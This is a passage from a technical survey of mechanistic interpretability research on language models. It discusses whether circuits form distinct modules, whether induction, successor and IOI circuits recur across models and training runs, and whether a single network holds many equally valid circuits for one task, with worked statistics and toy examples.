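Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test the formal–functional distinction. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional ones, including IOI, recalling capital cities and continuing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the edges with a refined version of edge attribution patching and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's edges.

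They compared these circuits in two ways. One was the overlap in edges (IoU). The other was cross-task faithfulness, for which they ran the circuit from one task on another task and computed

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m_C$ is the circuit's performance on the new task, $m$ is the full model's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the performance when every edge carries activations from an altered input with a different correct answer. A score of 1 means the borrowed circuit does the new task as well as the full model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

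| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits gives hardly any sign of a language module, since two grammar circuits share only slightly more edges than a grammar circuit shares with a circuit for facts or reasoning. Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division using cross-task faithfulness. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. The division became sharper when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs.

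But the faithfulness scores are low in absolute terms, even within a group. The typical grammar circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another grammar task. Narrower families of tasks may share more. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports one such result.

Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit in a model included all of the model's MLPs, even when the circuit was for a task with no linguistic content. Removing the parts common to all circuits shrank each circuit by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. If models have modules, we would have to look for them among the neurons inside MLPs, because whole MLPs are too coarse a unit to show them.

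### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues did this. They also divided functional competence into three domains that correspond to different networks in the brain: formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. Including language, they studied four domains. Their six models, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

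Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". Han and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model got both answers right, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time (chance is 25%). They then scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching:

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

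The first factor is the difference in neuron $i$'s activation between the two inputs. The second is the gradient of $L$, the gap in logits between the two answers, with respect to that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change in input and also affects the answer, whereas a localizer measures only the response. If we double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, the model's output doesn't change, and neither does the score, because the first factor doubles and the second halves.

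For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and calculated the overlap for every pair of tasks. To test whether these neurons matter, they ran the model on one task while giving another task's neurons the activations they have on the first task's alternative input. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
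|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Average over all pairs | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In every model, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. Ablating a domain's neurons did about ten times as much damage within that domain as outside it. Language is the most distinct domain, since disabling its neurons barely affects reasoning. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference under ablation isn't statistically significant.

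The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If we give each domain equal weight, the accuracy lost within a domain falls from 25.9 to about 19 points, which is still much more than the loss in other domains.

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap alone, without domain labels. The clusters mostly matched the intended domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Han and colleagues set the number of clusters to four in advance, so the result doesn't show that there are four domains.

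Each of these modules is a scattered set of neurons that operate alongside neurons from other modules, rather than a distinct region like a brain area. Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language domain also has a substantial number in the early layers.

### Shared vocabulary and other explanations

Tasks in one domain tend to use the same words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. The overlap might therefore reflect what the prompts are about rather than how the model solves the tasks.

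To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. It got both answers right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both inputs. Its overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them, but most of this came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. So the finer division among kinds of reasoning seems to appear only in models that can do the reasoning. But GPT-2 small is much older than the other models and about 200 to 1,000 times smaller, which could also explain the difference. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it could do the tasks, would have been a better control.

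They also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best measure used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence) and reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for word counts. In a regression on all pairs of tasks, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for any one of these similarity measures, although the effect was smallest when they controlled for sentence embeddings.

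These controls compare the prompts but not the answers, although the attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, where many neurons may help produce a particular kind of output. Most arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples and end in a one-word label. Some of the overlap within domains could therefore come from neurons that prepare a number or a label, which would look like part of a reasoning module.

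How separate the modules look also depends on the cut-off. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, a ratio of only 1.4. They note that overlap must rise as the sets get larger, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the change. Most of it must come from moderately important neurons that serve several domains, which means the modules are distinct mainly in their most important neurons.

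### Agreement between models

The six models agree well on which tasks share neurons. Han and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which here compares how two models rank pairs of tasks by neuron overlap. One such comparison is whether addition overlaps more with multiplication or with verb agreement. Leaving ties aside, $\tau$ is the proportion of comparisons on which the two models agree minus the proportion on which they disagree. The average $\tau$ was 0.70, which means that two models agree on about 85% of comparisons on average.

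This may sound like evidence that the same circuits recur in different models, but $\tau$ never matches a neuron in one model with a neuron in another. If $A$ and $B$ are the neuron sets for two tasks and $\pi$ is any reordering of the model's neurons, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\pi(A), \pi(B)) = \mathrm{IoU}(A, B)$$

The statistic rightly stays the same under relabelling, but it would also stay the same if the neurons did something else entirely. Suppose addition and multiplication share neurons that estimate the size of the result in one model, and neurons that work out its last digit in another. If the shared sets are equally large, the two models have the same overlap, even though no role-preserving isomorphism exists between the shared parts.

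The six models also differ in architecture, size or training data, and none is a second training run of another. Their agreement shows that the separation between domains holds across training recipes, but not whether retraining one of them would produce the same circuits.

### How much two tasks in a module share

Formal reasoning tasks have an average overlap of 14.2%, which is low for tasks that supposedly use the same module. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so two formal reasoning tasks share about a quarter of their top neurons. That is far more than the thousandth that random sets of 0.1% would share, but the 6% that two tasks from different domains typically share is also far above chance.

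The average overlap is compatible with two different arrangements. All 20 formal reasoning tasks might share one core, made up of a quarter of each task's neurons. Or each task might use a different quarter of a pool four times the size of one task's set. In that case each neuron would serve about five of the 20 tasks, and almost none would serve all of them. Only the first arrangement could contain a circuit for formal reasoning in general, but both would look equally modular in a table of average overlaps.

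The evidence is even weaker for logic. Only four of the 20 formal reasoning tasks involve logic, so only 12 of the domain's 380 ordered pairs consist of two logic tasks. We can't infer from the domain average that logic has its own module, let alone its own circuit.

The logic tasks also keep the premises fixed and change only the question. One task gives "U or W" and "not U", then asks which of two statements is right or, in the other version, which is wrong. A neuron that represents the conclusion W gets an attribution score of zero if its activation is the same in both versions. The method may therefore find neurons that handle "right" and "wrong" but miss those that perform the inference.

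### Twenty circuits in one module

Even a perfectly clean module can contain many circuits. Imagine a module of six interchangeable neurons, each of which adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. The model answers correctly if the total is at least 3. Any three of the neurons are then enough, and any two are too few, so the number of minimal circuits is

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6 \times 5 \times 4}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 20$$

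Two different circuits picked at random from these 20 have an average IoU of only 0.33, and the circuit formed by neurons 1 to 3 shares no neurons with the one formed by neurons 4 to 6. Yet the module as a whole is stable. No other task uses its neurons, ablating all six destroys the behaviour, and retraining might reproduce all six exactly, and with them all 20 circuits. If the neurons differed slightly in strength, a search that kept only the top three could easily pick different ones in each run.

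Under Wang and colleagues' stricter criteria, the six neurons count as a single circuit, as do the two circuits in their toy model. The 20 circuits in this example can also be seen as one circuit under different labels, since all the neurons do the same job. But neurons in a module can do different jobs. If three of them recall memorised sums, the other three work out the sum digit by digit, and no mixture of the two groups works, the module has only two minimal circuits. These do different things, and no relabelling turns one into the other.

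One experiment gives some reason to suspect redundancy in real modules. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B, this time replacing each neuron's activation with its average instead of its value on the alternative input. The accuracy lost within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 19.6 to 6.2 for language. For physical and social reasoning it was below 2 points. They explain that the alternative values push the model towards the wrong answer, while average values only withhold information. With these neurons set to their averages, the model still solves most of the problems. Other neurons may be able to do the same job, or the top 0.1% may have been doing only a small part of it.

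A faithfulness test would help to separate these possibilities, but Han and colleagues don't report one. They show that interfering with the top neurons harms performance, but not whether those neurons could do a task with everything else ablated. They also scored only MLP neurons, while the best-understood circuits, for induction and IOI, consist mainly of attention heads. They found sets of important neurons but didn't identify any edges between them or what each neuron computes.

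### What the modular view establishes

The main finding still holds. In six models from four families, the neurons with the strongest effect on grammar have very little effect on reasoning, and the neurons for formal and physical reasoning mostly affect their own domains. This pattern would not appear if the models spread every function evenly over their neurons. The evidence for a separate social module is weaker, and the separation between functions declines quickly outside the most important neurons.

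Han and colleagues suggest that modularity emerges because it prevents interference. A model often has to parse a sentence and reason about its content at the same time, and separate neurons keep the two processes from mixing. Separation also makes learning about one domain less likely to overwrite what the model has learned about another. They haven't tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and it implies that other training runs will also produce modular models. It doesn't imply that those runs will produce the same mechanisms, or that each module will contain only one circuit.

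For some purposes, knowing the module is enough. To disable the behaviour in the six-neuron example, a researcher needs to know which neurons belong to the module and ablate at least four of them. It doesn't matter which of the 20 circuits they found. A researcher who found one circuit, assumed it was unique and ablated only its three neurons would see no change in the model's answers.

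## The view that the same circuits recur in different models

The same tasks share neurons in all six of Han and colleagues' models, but those neurons could still compute different things in each model. According to the universality hypothesis, the computations recur too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated it as "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They studied image classifiers and had seen curve-detecting neurons in four architectures. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal.

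They cared about universality because it determines what kind of interpretability research makes sense. If every species had an unrelated anatomy, they argue, biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality is mostly false, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it's true in the strongest sense, one analysis would apply to many models, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. Olsson and colleagues point out that language model researchers often assume a version of universality without saying so. For example, researchers widely accept that previous-token heads form in many transformers.

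Olah and colleagues also described what good evidence would require. Researchers would first have to find the same features in several layers of several models, and rule out features that are merely correlated with them. They would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model. Most of the evidence from language models falls well short of this standard.

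### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, so we should find a one-to-one mapping between the features and circuits of any two models that preserves their roles. In the weak version, models share underlying principles, but the features and circuits that implement them are partly arbitrary. We should then expect the same motifs, such as one attention head feeding the key of another, to recur across models but be combined differently in each.

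Their own experiments show how the two can come apart. They trained small networks on a family of mathematical problems that includes addition modulo 113. A network can solve this by choosing a whole number $k$, turning the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines, and giving each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

The cosine is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. This works for every $k$ from 1 to 56 (larger values only repeat the same cosines), so there are 56 versions of the circuit, and a network may use any combination of them. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks consistently learned the same general algorithm but differed in which versions they used. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Someone who has analysed one network therefore knows to look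 for cosines in the next, but not which ones.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best candidate for a universal part of language models. Most of the evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who in 2022 scored every attention head in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly and early in training in every standard model with more than one layer. In the larger models, they formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

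Outside researchers soon found induction heads in other models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (an open model family from EleutherAI) and found candidates in both. Adam Scherlis and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went further with their own two-layer models without MLPs. They replaced the attention pattern of the previous-token head with a perfect one, which recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. A simple idealised pattern for the induction head recovered about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. They also confirmed that the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head's key largely determines where the induction head attends. Their work comes closest to the standard that Olah and colleagues set, though only in very small models.

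The wiring doesn't always recur, however. Olsson and colleagues report seeing signs in GPT-2 of the second induction algorithm, which relies on position codes in the residual stream. In the text "Mr D urs ley … Mr D", an earlier head at the second "D" attends to the first "D" and copies its position, 2. The induction head shifts this to 3 and attends to the token there, "urs". The earlier head is therefore a kind of duplicate-token head rather than a previous-token head, and it feeds the induction head's query rather than its key. The two circuits fail both conditions for a role-preserving isomorphism, yet their induction heads pass the same behavioural test.

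Another experiment by Olsson and colleagues suggests why induction is so common. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads because they need the output of a head in an earlier layer. They modified the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token. One-layer models then showed the sharp improvement in using earlier context that normally requires two layers. Text is full of repetition, and a transformer has few simple ways to exploit it. Models might agree much less on tasks that allow a wider range of solutions.

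### A replication with a spectral method

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in newer models with a procedure that has three steps. The first ranks heads by how varied their outputs are. Xu collects a head's outputs on many prompts in a matrix, computes its singular values $\sigma_i$ (which measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions), and calculates

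$$PR = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A head that always writes in one direction has a $PR$ of 1, and a head that spreads its output evenly over ten directions has a $PR$ of 10. Summing $PR$ over training gives high scores to heads whose output keeps depending on the content of the text.

The second step checks where each head attends. An induction score of 50 means that a head puts 50 times as much attention on the correct position as it would if it attended evenly. In a sequence of 256 tokens, that is about a fifth of its total attention. The third step ablates all heads that score above a threshold and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

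Xu reports that a group of three to six induction heads is necessary in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The three largest models differ in training data or architecture. OLMoE, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token.

| Model | Induction score before ablation | Heads in the group that best fits this model | Share of the effect captured by a threshold of 50 |
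|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 6 to 11 | 94% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 2 | 95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 100% |

Xu had set the threshold of 50 using Pythia-410M, so the last column is direct evidence that something learned from one model can be useful in others. But the second column shows that these models hardly ever solve this version of the task, in which the prompts contain a single repeated pair of random tokens. A score of 1% on Xu's 2,000 sequences is about 20 correct answers, which leaves little performance for an ablation to remove.

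The spectral step also contributes less to this result than the title suggests. Xu acknowledges that in models of about a billion parameters, it ranks general-purpose heads in the first two layers above the induction heads. The result therefore depends on the attention test and the ablations. The attention test selects heads of one type and doesn't check which earlier heads feed them, so Xu has shown that induction heads recur and matter, but hasn't shown either for the two-step circuit.

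### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found another recurring type of head, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". To score a head, they pass a token's embedding through the model's first MLP and the head's $W^V W^O$, then convert the result directly to logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the score, so scores can be compared across models.

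Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The threshold for counting as a successor head is fairly easy to pass, because the numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two-thirds of the listed tokens, so a head that handles only numerals could qualify. More detailed evidence comes from Pythia-1.4B, where the input to the best successor head contains features for a number's last digit, so that "2", "32" and "February" share one. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth". Similar edits that raised the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but failed for days and letters. Gould and colleagues saw similar number features in other models, but they claim only weak universality.

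### IOI across sizes and over training

The IOI circuit is a harder test because it has more parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the same broad procedure in GPT-2 medium that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium can also answer questions about the colours of listed objects, and 25 of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks serve both. Reuse across tasks is part of what Olah and colleagues meant by universality, but it counts against the idea that each function has its own circuit.

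Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed IOI and three other simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models, for which EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints (saved versions) each. They worked out the IOI circuit in the final version of Pythia-160M by hand and divided it into three steps. Induction heads inform S-inhibition heads, these direct the name movers, and the name movers act on the output together with copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated tokens. (Such heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but for it in Pythia.) For each step, they then measured

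$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads named in the step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could feed the same target}}$$

where the effect is the change in the gap between the two names' logits. At each checkpoint they chose the heads afresh, by their behaviour and by whether ablating them did harm. The share can therefore stay constant while the heads change.

They found this in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Meanwhile, individual heads in Pythia-160M changed function. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the model's ability to compensate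 for lost components contributes to these changes, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

Relabelling can't explain the second change, because the two heads are in different layers. So a single training run can replace a circuit's components without visibly disrupting performance. This is hard to reconcile with a version of universality in which specific components matter. Larger models kept more of their components between checkpoints, although the circuit for choosing pronouns sometimes changed substantially even late in training.

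The circuits also differed with model size, as Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, while the larger models do, and larger models' circuits generally contain more components. With a share of 50%, the other half of the effect could still come from components that differ from model to model. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, and that all Pythia models share a design and training setup. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared IOI in models from different families and found much less agreement.

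### Whether researchers find only what they look for

The list of universal heads might reflect how researchers search more than what models contain. Researchers look in new models for the types of head they already know, and they have no name or test for a head that does something peculiar to one model. A catalogue built this way will consist mostly of heads that recur.

The usual reply is that researchers compute these scores for every head rather than picking favorable examples by hand. Xu also checks against chance by measuring each head's attention to randomly chosen positions and setting a threshold that only 1% of these random scores exceed. In four of the five models with published figures, between 18% and 27% of heads had induction scores above this threshold. In OLMo 1B, 4.7% did. Chance alone would put only about 1% of heads above it, so induction heads are clearly not a statistical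 accident.

Scoring every head addresses the concern about cherry-picking, but it shows only that each model contains some heads of a given type. It can't identify heads for which no test exists, and Xu estimates that only 17% to 19% of heads in the smaller models do specialised work that the method can identify. A high score also doesn't show what else a head does. When Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B's successor head on ordinary text, incrementing accounted for only about 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The same head also helps to complete acronyms, and a successor head in another model might have a different second function.

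Methods that don't start from named types would help here. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trains one set of sparse features on two vision models, then looks for features that belong to both models' circuits for recognising a class of image. A few hundred shared features typically recover 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. This result is much closer to the original claim than a count of induction heads. However, training on both models together may favour shared features, because one feature that works for both can replace two separate ones, and the result may not carry over to language.

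### What agreement between families implies for retraining

This evidence mainly addresses one of the three questions in the opening section, whether a circuit returns when a model is retrained with the same recipe, and it does so indirectly. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 differ in their random seeds as well as in their data and architecture. If a type of head appears in all of them, it probably doesn't depend on a particular seed, so we should expect retrained models to have it too. This inference covers only what researchers compared, which is usually whether a type of head is present and seldom how it is wired.

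Differences between models don't support the conclusion that circuits aren't reproducible. Pythia-160M might lack duplicate-token heads for indirect object identification (IOI) because it is small, or because of its particular random initialization. Comparing it with more model families couldn't separate these explanations, but retraining it from different initializations could.

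## The view that one model holds many circuits for the same task

Comparing circuits across training runs assumes that each run has one circuit. On the third view, a single trained model contains many different circuits for the same task, and a researcher reports whichever one the search happened to find. The evidence comes from toy networks small enough for researchers to list every possible circuit, and from repeated searches of GPT-2 small for circuits that overlap as little as possible. The toy networks clearly have many explanations. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because its circuits share a few edges that account for most of their performance.

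### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small MLPs to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then counted the explanations of each network that met the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability.

A complete explanation names an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs, and researchers can start from either end. If they start from the place, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then work out what its neurons compute. If they start from the algorithm, they propose a series of steps and use interchange interventions to find neurons that behave like those steps. Each route can fail to give a unique answer in two ways:

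- Several circuits may reproduce the outputs perfectly.
- One circuit may have several interpretations, which assign different gates to its neurons.
- Several algorithms may pass all the interchange interventions.
- One algorithm may fit several parts of the network (different subspaces of its activations).

Méloux and colleagues found many possible explanations for a single XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. With the rest of the network removed, 85 different circuits still got every input right, and they had an average of 536 interpretations each. The researchers also tested whether the network matched particular algorithms. They tried only two, but both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

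### Two readings of the same neurons

An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 4h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
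| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. Each hidden neuron has three activation levels, but a logic gate has only two outputs, so we have to choose where to split the levels. If we split $h_1$ or $h_2$ between 0 and 1, that neuron computes OR. If we split it between 1 and 2, it computes AND. XOR is "OR but not AND", so we can read $h_1$ as the OR and $h_2$ as the AND, or the other way round. Both readings match the activations on every input.

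An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but set $h_1$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, which still counts as a 1 if we treat anything above 0.5 as a 1. We should expect this if $h_1$ computes OR, since OR is 1 in both cases. If $h_1$ computed AND, the output should have dropped to 0. The OR reading passes every test of this kind, while the AND reading fails.

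When Méloux and colleagues start from a circuit, they check interpretations only against the activations on ordinary inputs, which partly explains why they find so many. For one circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations. Four of these assign the same gates to the hidden neurons and differ only in the output gate. The two neurons that feed the output always have opposite values on ordinary inputs, and the four gates give different results only when those values are equal. Ordinary inputs therefore can't distinguish the four interpretations, but an intervention on one of the two neurons could.

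Starting from the algorithm is stricter. In the same network, only 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed, and those four can be placed in the network in 12 ways in total. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether a given activation counts as 0 or 1, so they are one algorithm under different labels. Some of the variety is real, though, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can serve as the OR, which gives even the simplest formula two possible locations.

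### How the counts grow

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many random seeds and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. The counts for circuits are lower bounds because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

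However, Méloux and colleagues don't require circuits to be minimal, so many of the circuits they count may contain one another. They doubt that preferring sparse circuits would solve the problem, because doing so didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss a quite different explanation because it needs one extra node.

The circuit a search finds can also depend on how the search deletes parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows this with a toy network that combines five neurons by XOR. The first neuron gives the right answer, and the other four form two pairs whose members cancel out. In a circuit made of the first neuron and one pair, removing only one member of the pair breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the answer correct. A search that deletes one part at a time could therefore stop at three neurons when one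 is enough.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to language models, which are much wider than these networks and perform far more tasks. Wider networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, also studied small Boolean networks and confirmed the effect of width. It also found that training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits, so a network can have many circuits without having many mechanisms.

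Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be attached to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

### Searching GPT-2 small for circuits that differ

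In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits repeatedly, penalising each search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Listing every circuit is infeasible because the model's graph has about 32,500 edges at the level of detail usual in this work.

Their search trains a mask, much as Edge Pruning does. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$, which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability that the edge stays in the circuit. Edges outside the circuit carry zeros, and Chen and colleagues use the word "sheaf" for a circuit that still works under this condition. Once a search has found a set of edges $R$, the next one adds the penalty

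$$L_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The full loss adds this penalty to three other terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w_1 L_{\text{size}} + w_2 L_{\text{removal}} + w_3 L_{\text{reuse}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards using few edges, and the third rewards completeness, which here means that the model fails at the task once the circuit's edges are removed. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much the last three terms count.

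For indirect object identification (IOI), Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both predict the right name every time, yet they share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. When they removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. They got similar results on grammar tasks and on a docstring task, where the model has to fill in the right argument name in a Python function's documentation.

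| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge overlap with penalty | Edge overlap without penalty | Component overlap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| "Margaret is describing" → "herself", not "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| "Ruth wasn't discussing" → "herself", not "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| "This woman sees these" → "eyes", not "eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
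| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

The last column shows that the paired circuits mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Each IOI circuit includes about 70% of the model's components, so neither narrows the task down to a small part of the model. Chen and colleagues reply that their search limits the number of edges, not components. That is true, but it means their result concerns wiring and doesn't show that separate groups of heads can each do the task.

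They also searched Pythia-160M, where 20 circuits for IOI had 2,215 edges on average and only 39 in common. These circuits were less accurate, at about 80%. Both models are tiny by current standards, so we don't know whether the same is true of large models.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to what one would expect by chance. We can check this from the sizes they report. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, drawn from about 32,500, would share on average

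$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32{,}500} \approx 46 \text{ edges}$$

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1.9%. The real circuits share 96 edges, about twice as many as chance would produce, even though the search penalised every shared edge. The difference is more than seven standard deviations. Some of the excess may arise because every working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some edges are more useful for this than others. Without the penalty, two searches for IOI shared 18.5% of their edges, roughly ten times the chance level.

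Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for each task. The IOI circuits found with the penalty had 929 edges on average and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

The paper's own figures, however, suggest that the circuits share a small set of edges. The first two circuits shared 213 edges, an overlap of 13%, so the pair with 4.1% isn't typical. The number common to all circuits fell to 41 after five circuits, 17 after eleven and 11 after sixteen, then stayed at 11 through the twentieth. Three random sets of edges the same size as these circuits would share less than one edge on average. An appendix suggests that the shared edges could be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

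The 11 shared edges make up 0.15% of the 7,382 edges in the union. This percentage gives every edge the same weight, and it tends to fall with each new circuit because any new edge makes the union larger. To judge how different the circuits are, we need to know what the shared edges do.

### Three edges that all twenty circuits share

When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 shared edges alone, with all other edges at zero, they still got more than 90% of IOI sentences right. An exhaustive search among the 11 then found three edges that reach 86.7%. They form a single chain:

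- from the input to the first MLP
- from that MLP to the value of head 10.7
- from head 10.7 to the output

All 20 circuits contain the same short path, which solves most of the task by itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the path's three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned these edges from the start of the search, they never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. For IOI as a whole, the evidence fits one small core with about 900 interchangeable extras at least as well as it fits 20 separate mechanisms.

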